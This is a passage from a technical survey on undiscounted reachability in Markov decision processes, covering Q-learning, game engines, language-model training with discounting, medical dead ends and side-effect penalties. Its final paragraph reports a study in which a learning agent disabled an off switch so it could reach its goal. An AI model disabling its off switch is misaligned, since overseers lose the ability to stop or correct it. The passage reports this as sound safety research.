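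The same argument works for every finite MDP. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, for the same reason as with the rising discount factors. The method therefore returns only optimal policies after some stage.

The learner can't determine when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the transition probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues use the numbers of states and actions and the denominators of the probabilities to derive a lower bound on the gap between optimal and suboptimal policies. For the staircase, this bound is about 10⁻¹¹⁵ and would guarantee optimal policies only from stage 383.

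The number of runs per stage in the proof is also impractical. The learner must see every transition often enough, and the proof only guarantees that a single run includes a given transition with probability at least (μp/|A|)ⁿ, where μ is the probability of taking a random action and p is the current guess. With μ = 0.1, the staircase would need more than 10²⁸ runs in stage 7.

In practice the method found good policies much sooner. Palasamudram and colleagues adjusted the algorithm for practical use and tested it on nine models from a standard verification collection. The policies' success rates settled at stage 2 in the median model. The bounds on the value, which are needed to show that a policy is good, took far longer. For the dining philosophers, a classic model of processes that compete for shared resources, the upper and lower bounds only began to close around stage 16, long after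 the learner had found an optimal policy.

### Q-learning without a discount

All of the methods just described, except the algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues and the two-player method, build a model of the environment by estimating its transition probabilities. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it stores only estimated values. Chang and Bansal showed in October 2026 that it converges to the maximum reachability probabilities without a discount factor, provided that the non-terminal states contain no end components. The algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues is also model-free and gives PAC bounds, but it needs p_min, whereas Q-learning needs no numerical parameter of the MDP.

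The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), initially 0. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of dead ends at 0. Each time it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Ordinary Q-learning adds the reward and multiplies the maximum by γ. Here γ is 1, and the fixed value of the target replaces the reward. The step size α is 1/N, where N counts how often the learner has taken a in s, so Q(s, a) is the average of all the values the update has used.

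Suppose the robot has no "wait" action. If it tries "direct" and arrives, Q(start, direct) becomes 1. If it falls on the second try, the estimate becomes 1/2. The estimate is the fraction of tries that succeeded, which converges to 0.9 over many tries.

The proof of convergence needs a substitute for the discount factor, which in ordinary Q-learning shrinks the error at every update. Chang and Bansal use the scaling described earlier for value iteration, which divides the error at s by T(s), the longest expected time to the target or a dead end. Each action takes one step, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. If the error at every state s′ is at most E × T(s′) before an exact update, the error at s is at most E × (T(s) − 1) afterwards, so the bound at s is multiplied by 1 − 1/T(s).

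For example, an error of 0.5 at corridor 1, where T is 5, becomes an error of 0.495 for "detour" at the start state, where T is 5.95. The scaled error falls from 0.1 to about 0.083.

In practice, each update uses one random next state instead of the average over all of them. This adds noise with mean zero, which averages out if the learner tries every action infinitely often and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate, such as 1/N. Once the error in every estimate is less than half the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one, a greedy policy takes only best-valued actions. For the robot, an error below 0.045 is enough. If there are no end components, such a policy is optimal.

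### The order of updates

Convergence can be extremely slow when the target is many steps away. On its first trip through the corridor, the robot updates corridors 1 to 4 each from the next state, whose estimate is still 0, and corridor 5 from the target, whose value is 1. On the second trip, corridor 4's estimate becomes the average of 0 and 1. Each state's estimate includes all the outdated values from earlier updates, so the estimate for "detour" is about 0.40 after 100 tries, 0.78 after 1,000 and 0.93 after 10,000. The robot needs about 4,500 tries before "detour" has a higher estimate than "direct". The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the distance to the target.

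Chang and Bansal therefore also test a version that stores each run and applies its updates in reverse order. After the robot's first successful detour, these updates set the value of corridor 5 to 1, then corridor 4, and so on back to the start. From then on, the estimate for "detour" is its observed success rate.

Reversing the order requires a separate proof, because each update now uses values that depend on what happened later in the same run, so the noise no longer has mean zero. Chang and Bansal compare each update with the one they would get using the table from the start of the run. The two differ by at most the sum of the step sizes in the run, which shrinks to 0.

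Both versions store two numbers per state-action pair. The largest benchmark has 27,766 states and 45,636 state-action pairs, so a full table of its transition probabilities would have about 1.3 billion entries. A model that records only observed transitions would be much smaller.

### Nine benchmarks

Chang and Bansal compared their two versions with the staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues on nine verification models. They gave each method five runs per model and 36 hours per run. They counted the samples each method needed before its error in the start state's value stayed below 0.01, using the midpoint of the staged method's upper and lower bounds as its estimate. The table gives the median counts for three of the six models with an optimum of 1 and for all three of the others.

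| Model | Best probability | Reverse order | Normal order | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | never | never |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | never |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | never |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | never | never |

The reverse-order version reached the required accuracy on all nine models, while the staged method did so on only two. However, the smallest sample counts are weak evidence of how well the algorithm learns probabilities. Six of the nine models have an optimum of 1, and on these the reverse-order version needed between 5 and 215 samples. Chang and Bansal explain this with a theorem. If every final state the agent can reach is a target, replaying a single successful run backwards sets every estimate along it to exactly 1. Under that condition,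 and without end components, every policy reaches the target with probability 1, so the learner has no bad action to avoid and the sample count is the length of one run.

For zeroconf, the best probability is so low that the initial estimate of 0 is already accurate to within 0.01. After 36 hours, the error of both versions was still 0.00002, the same size as the probability itself.

That leaves pacman and csma as the only models on which the learner had to find a probability that neither its starting values nor a single run already gave. The reverse-order version took 10,000 samples on pacman, 1,500 times fewer than the normal order, and 10 million on csma. Chang and Bansal point out that the staged method's error on csma started near zero before it had learned anything, because its starting bounds of 0 and 1 have a midpoint of 0.5, which is close to the true probability.

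The comparison also measures only the accuracy of the value estimates. Palasamudram and colleagues found that their method's policies were optimal long before its bounds closed, so a late or missing entry in the table doesn't mean the method lacked a good policy. Comparing the policies' success rates would show which method finds good behaviour sooner. The stopping rule for the Q-learning runs also can't be used in practice, because it ended a run once all the estimates were close to the true values, which the experimenters had computed beforehand.

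Chang and Bansal merged the end components in pacman, csma and zeroconf before training. They describe the restriction to MDPs without non-terminal end components as a building block, since merging turns any MDP into one of these. Merging is straightforward with the model, but a learner with only samples must first decide whether a region it has never left has an exit. On the landing with two levers, no fixed number of pulls can settle this. The staged method handles it by retesting each region with ever smaller guesses of p_min. Chang and Bansal name learning on arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step for their own algorithm.

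## Use in games, language models and safety

Chang and Bansal's learner stores two numbers for every action in every state. Go has far too many positions to store values this way, so AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, uses a neural network to estimate a position's value from the board. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, defines the reward as 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount. A position's value is therefore 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, so a value of 0.6 means an 80% chance of winning.

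### AlphaGo's half-point win

Go involves no chance, so under perfect play every position is either won or lost, and its maximum-reachability value is 1 or 0. AlphaGo's values lie in between because they describe imperfect players. Silver and colleagues trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo's strongest policy network played against itself. The value network therefore estimates V^π for that policy, not V∗. An earlier attempt with complete human games failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the network memorised the results.

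AlphaGo also searches ahead. It combines the network's estimates with the results of fast simulated games and plays the move that the search visited most often. The version that weighted the two equally won at least 95% of its games against the other versions.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat, DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explained that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win.

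AlphaGo's objective gives a reward of 1 for a win by half a point or by 20 points, so it doesn't favour narrow wins. They are likely, though, when a player can give up points for safety. Suppose one move keeps a ten-point lead and wins with probability 0.995, while another gives up nine points to settle a complicated fight and wins with probability 0.998. The second move is better under this objective. A single half-point win isn't enough to tell whether AlphaGo gave up points for safety, since indifference to the margin or a strong opponent could produce the same score.

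KataGo, a later open-source Go program, adds a small reward for points. Smith (2021), in *KataGo*, a mailing-list discussion, gives the formula from memory as the result, 1 or −1, plus 0.1 × arctan(final score), and reports that KataGo avoids the "slack" moves that other programs play when ahead. The extra term also changes which move is best. A certain win by half a point is worth 1.046. A move that wins by ten points with probability q and otherwise loses by ten is worth 1.147 × (2q − 1), which is higher once q exceeds 0.956, so the program would accept a 4% risk of losing for nine and a half more points.

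### Delaying a won game

The theory also predicts that an agent will be indifferent to the length of a game. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, observed this in Hex, a board game in which two players fill cells until one of them has a chain across the board. They studied an agent trained with the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, on a 9 × 9 board. In one position the agent could win immediately, but it favoured a move that won one turn later in most of 100 searches. In another position it had a guaranteed win, and nearly every move had an estimated value above 0.98. The agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games played from there.

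Lovering and colleagues point out that these moves aren't necessarily mistakes, because the agent can still win. They suggest the same explanation for a move that commentators called slack in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The agent often failed to complete a winning Hex pattern when it could delay and still win, so they tested its grasp of these patterns in positions where completing the pattern was the only way to win.

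A player can't delay for long in Hex, because each move fills a cell and a game on this board lasts at most 81 moves. Hex also has no draws, so a player that never gives up a won position must win. Hex has no end components among its unfinished positions, but chess does because pieces can move back and forth. A chess player who delays too long can lose the win, since the fifty-move rule lets the opponent claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

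Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method, became known for such shuffling, which Smith calls "trolling" in won games. The search in programs of this type helps explain why the habit persists. It picks moves by adding a bonus to each move's average value. The bonus is proportional to the prior probability that a policy network gives the move, divided by one plus the number of visits so far. If all the values are equal, the search evens out the bonuses and so visits moves roughly in proportion to their priors. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, Leela's training then uses these visit counts as the target for the policy network, so when every move wins, training tends to reproduce the network's existing preferences.

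Leela's developers responded with a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists hoped-for uses that include steering the search towards shorter wins and generating training games with less shuffling. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes the resulting term in the search as small and optional. The term resembles the second stage of the two-stage criterion, except that the program adds it to the value instead of using it only to break ties. It is unclear whether the term helped, and a participant in the discussion that Smith started remarked that the project lacked the experiments to tell.

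### What endgame tables leave out

For chess endings with up to seven pieces, programmers have computed the result of every position under perfect play. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the seven-piece collection covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes. Chess Programming Wiki's *Syzygy Bases* describes two kinds of table, one giving only the outcome (win, draw or loss) and the other giving the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

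The outcome table is exactly V∗, but choosing moves by it doesn't guarantee a win from a won position. Many moves may keep the win, and a player who picks any of them each time may never deliver checkmate. The robot that can always wait has the same problem. The distance table solves it by breaking ties between winning moves, as the ranks did earlier for tied actions. A game can contain only finitely many captures and pawn moves, so a player who keeps the win and always gets closer to the next capture or pawn move, or to checkmate, eventually wins.

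The distances can be very long. Lichess reports a chess ending in which preparing a winning pawn advance takes 656 half-moves. The fifty-move rule allows only 100, so the position is a draw under that rule but a win without it.

According to the forum thread *syzygy question*, an engine should use outcome tables during its search and distance tables for the current position. Following the distances strictly can produce unnatural moves. The chess program Stockfish therefore uses the distance table only to rule out moves that would spoil the result, then searches the remaining moves without tables.

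In August 2018 Leela could read outcome tables but not distance tables. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explains that, from a seven-piece position with a 99% chance of winning, Leela might give away material to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as won, and so valued at 100%. It then had to win that position by itself, and it often drew or lost.

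The 99% estimates V^π, how often Leela wins if it plays out the game itself, while the 100% is V∗, the result a perfect player would get. If Leela could win the six-piece ending only 80% of the time, the exchange lowered its chance of winning from 99% to 80%. Using exact values can therefore make an agent perform worse if it can't follow the policy that attains them.

A month later the developers tried using the tables in training. *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018) describes a procedure that finds each point in a self-play game where a capture or pawn move leaves at most five pieces, and replaces the game result for the preceding positions with the table's result. This moves the training target from V^π towards V∗. It also hides some of the harm done by dawdling, because a position that led to a won ending now counts as a win even if Leela later failed to win the game.

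In *Leela endgame training?*, a user complains that a recent network played aimlessly in a won queen endgame, despite having the tables. A reply blames rescoring and adds that Leela moves its pieces back and forth until the fifty-move draw approaches, then wins. One forum exchange is weak evidence, but the robot with a deadline could also wait until it had no spare steps.

### Errors in the estimates

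Indifference between winning moves explains slow wins but not lost ones, because a player with exact values never gives up a win. A user in *Endgame analysis* blames indifference for both, complaining that Leela doesn't look for the best move when many moves win and then throws the win away. Tests against endgame tables distinguish slow wins from lost ones.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on every nontrivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the outcome under perfect play, so choosing a slower win did not count. They compared an early network with a strong one, both without search and with 400 simulations per move. The table gives the number of mistakes in three endings.

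| Ending | Positions | Early network, no search | Early network, search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king and rook against king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| king and queen against king and rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| king and pawn against king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

The objective is the same in every column, yet training and search both remove mistakes, so these mistakes come from the estimates. In one position, the network gave a value of 0.91 to a king move that draws and 0.85 to one that wins. The search followed the network's error at first and needed about 12,000 simulations to settle on a winning move.

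*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, extended the comparison to some five-piece endings. Without search, Leela's network gave away 1.32% of the wins and 1.07% of the draws, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish's. Searching up to 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four sets of positions tested.

Neither test can detect endless waiting, because a program that always kept the win but never delivered checkmate would make no mistakes by this count. Haque and colleagues leave to future work how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from checkmate, and how often this triggers the fifty-move rule.

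### Language models rewarded for correct answers

Many developers train language models with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Ayoub and colleagues describe this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and a special token ends the response. Without discounting, a correct answer has a return of 1 whether it is 50 tokens long or 2,000, so the expected return is the success rate.

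Transitions in this MDP are deterministic because the chosen token is appended to the text. From any unfinished text with enough room left, some sequence of tokens gives the correct answer, so V∗ is 1 in almost every state. The only difficulty is finding a policy that attains this value for questions the model has not seen.

A language model's text grows with each token and developers limit its length, so no state recurs and there are no end components. The limit acts as a deadline. A model fails if it runs out of tokens before it answers, but length below the limit isn't directly penalized. Longer reasoning can also raise the chance of a correct answer, just as the detour raises the robot's chance of arriving. Training for accuracy alone can therefore make responses longer, which uses more computing time and slows the model down.

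Ayoub and colleagues added a discount factor to shorten the responses. As described earlier, a discount factor close enough to 1 should preserve accuracy and favour shorter correct answers. Their reward is

γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They left the final answer and the formatting undiscounted. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on one benchmark fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes omitted required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

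They trained four models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They also penalised large changes to the model, because a model that changes too fast under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Discounted training produces less text per question, so they adjusted the number of sampled answers where needed to keep the comparison fair.

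The table gives accuracy and average response length in tokens. The benchmarks are sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises in GSM8K to competition problems in AIME 2025.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
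| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |
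| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in nine of the twelve rows and rose by more in the other three. Those three rows are weak evidence that shorter reasoning is more accurate. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's rise from 14% to 19.33% means 29 correct answers instead of 21 out of 150 across five evaluation runs.

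Ayoub and colleagues describe the effect of response length on accuracy as contested, with many researchers claiming an inherent trade-off. They argue that responses can be shortened to some threshold, which depends on the model and the problem, before accuracy falls. Their results support this for the four models they trained, all from 2024. Undiscounted training had left these models' responses longer than necessary for accuracy.

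They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, with several discount factors. Stronger discounting gave shorter responses but could reduce accuracy. They attribute this to the objective's preference for short responses over correct ones, but the discounting was too weak to support this explanation. The strongest discount in this test had 1 − γ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, and responses could not exceed 1,536 tokens, so a correct response lost at most 0.08% of its reward. An optimal policy would therefore give up at most about 0.08 percentage points of accuracy for shorter responses.

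A larger fall must come from the training process. One likely cause is that GRPO normally divides the rewards for each question by their spread. If every sampled answer to a question is correct, length determines most of what the model learns from it, even though a difference of 100 tokens changes the reward by only 0.00005.

Ayoub and colleagues also treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. If weak enough, both rank models by accuracy first, but they can break ties differently because the penalty also applies to wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right half the time. One uses 100 tokens when it is right and 2,000 when it is wrong, and the other always uses 200. Discounting favours the first model, since only the length of correct answers matters. A token penalty favours the second, which uses 200 tokens on average, compared with 1,050 for the first.

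### Dead ends in medical treatment

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies earlier work on dead ends by Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues to medical records. A dead end here is a state from which the patient can no longer recover. The paper aims to identify treatments that are likely to lead to one, given the patient's current condition. It does not try to find the best treatment, which it describes as infeasible with fixed records and no way to experiment.

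In the terms used here, a treatment has two reachability values. The recovery value is the highest probability of recovery after the treatment, and the death value is the lowest probability of death, both assuming the best possible care afterwards. If every patient eventually recovers or dies, the two add up to 1, and a patient is in a dead end when the recovery value is 0. Assuming the best later care is useful for safety because better care afterwards can't make up for a treatment's low recovery value.

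The value must be undiscounted to equal the patient's maximum probability of recovery. With γ = 0.99, a patient who is certain to recover after 40 steps has a value of 0.67, while one who recovers in two steps with probability 0.7 and otherwise dies has a value of 0.69 and looks safer.

Estimating these values from records introduces other errors. The recovery value uses the best later treatment, and the treatment that looks best in limited data is often one whose patients were lucky, which makes dangerous situations look safer than they are. For example, if ten treatments each cure half of all patients and the records contain 20 patients for each, the best observed cure rate averages about 0.67. The records may also leave out something that affected the doctors' choices, such as how ill a patient looked. The recorded state then doesn't fully determine the chances of recovery, which an MDP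 requires it to do.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A designer may want the lowest-cost policy that succeeds often enough. Pan and colleagues minimise cost subject to a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. From states where no policy achieves p, the agent maximises this probability instead. The designer can therefore set a required success rate directly, without choosing how to weight cost against success.

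With such a limit, one fixed action per state may no longer be enough. Suppose the robot must arrive with probability at least 0.95 in as few steps as possible. "Direct" is not reliable enough and "detour" is more reliable than necessary, so the best policy chooses "direct" with probability 4/9 and "detour" with probability 5/9. It arrives with probability exactly 0.95, and its runs last 3.75 steps on average, compared with 5.95 for the detour alone.

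Pan and colleagues use the discounted value V described earlier to learn whether a policy meets the limit. When V is negative, −V/M is a lower bound on the probability of success. Discounting can make this bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 69 steps has a bound just below 0.5, so it would seem to fail a requirement of p = 0.5.

They therefore divide the bound by a compensation factor φ, the average of γ^τ over successful runs. For the robot at γ = 0.99, with the bottom of the stairs as the unsafe state, the results are:

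| Route | True probability | Bound −V/M | Bound divided by φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.9 | 0.792 | 0.8 |
| detour | 0.99 | 0.922 | 0.979 |

The division removes the effect of discounting, but the estimate is still too low because V also includes a penalty for each failure. For "direct", the corrected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

If V and φ were exact, the corrected number would be a lower bound on the probability of success, because −V/M can't exceed the average of γ^τ with failed runs counted as 0, which is φ times that probability. But neural networks estimate both V and φ, and the estimate of φ uses only the successful runs seen so far. If that estimate is too small, the corrected number can exceed the true probability. Pan and colleagues don't claim that the corrected number is a guaranteed bound.

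The method was tested on simulated robots and vehicles with p set to 0.5. With the same amount of training, it reached the target safely in 78% of runs on a navigation task and 89% on a flight task, compared with 62% and 74% for an earlier method designed for deterministic systems. V was also compared with a value based on the indicator of the target, which gives no signal until the agent first arrives. With the compensation factor applied to both, V succeeded in 78% to 94% of runs across four tasks, and the indicator version in 32% to 47%.

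These success rates are far above the required 50%, so p did not act as an exact limit. Pan and colleagues explain that each update tends to lower cost and raise success together. On a simulated hopping robot, any p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while higher values led to much higher cost for little further gain. With p = 0 the robot barely moved, since doing almost nothing had the lowest cost.

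### Lost reachability as a measure of side effects

An agent can reach its target and still do damage that its reward doesn't account for, such as breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna and colleagues use reachability to penalise this damage. They write R(x; y) for the maximum-reachability value of state x when y is the target, with or without a discount factor. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times a penalty, where the designer chooses β.

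The simplest penalty is 1 − R(x; b), where x is the current state and b is a baseline such as the starting state. Any irreversible change makes b unreachable and brings the full penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking more.

Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability, the average loss of reachability over all states y:

(1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0),

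where |S| is the number of states. Suppose the state records only which vases are intact, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking a hundred gives almost 1. The penalty now grows with the damage, but a hundred broken vases cost only twice as much as one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this.

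Relative reachability is an average that measures how many options the agent keeps open. It is not the probability of any event, because each R(x; y) assumes a policy that heads for y, and no single policy can attain all of these values at once.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the penalty applies only to irreversible changes, because a state the agent can return to with certainty keeps its full reachability. With γ = 0.99, a change that takes ten steps to undo is also penalized, because it lowers the reachability of the old state to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

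The choice of baseline matters as much. In one grid experiment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent that uses relative reachability takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. It doesn't do this if the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. In a second experiment, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the belt. With the same inaction baseline, the discounted version puts the vase back after collecting the reward, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The undiscounted version doesn't penalise moving the vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

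Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase falling off the belt two steps after the agent puts it there, Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what follows if the agent does nothing more. This baseline depends on inaction being safe. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

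Krakovna and colleagues' learner estimates R from the transitions it has seen and assumes that the environment is deterministic. If the robot took the direct route once and reached the charger, this method would set the charger's undiscounted reachability to 1 instead of its true value of 0.99. The exact calculation also compares all pairs of states, which they consider infeasible beyond small grids, so they propose using a set of representative states instead.

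Another experiment tested whether the agent would disable an off switch that would end the run before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline and the undiscounted penalty, the agent disabled the switch. This penalty counts only losses of reachability, and an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been switched off. Penalising gains as well as losses prevented this, but it can also discourage the agent from making useful changes.
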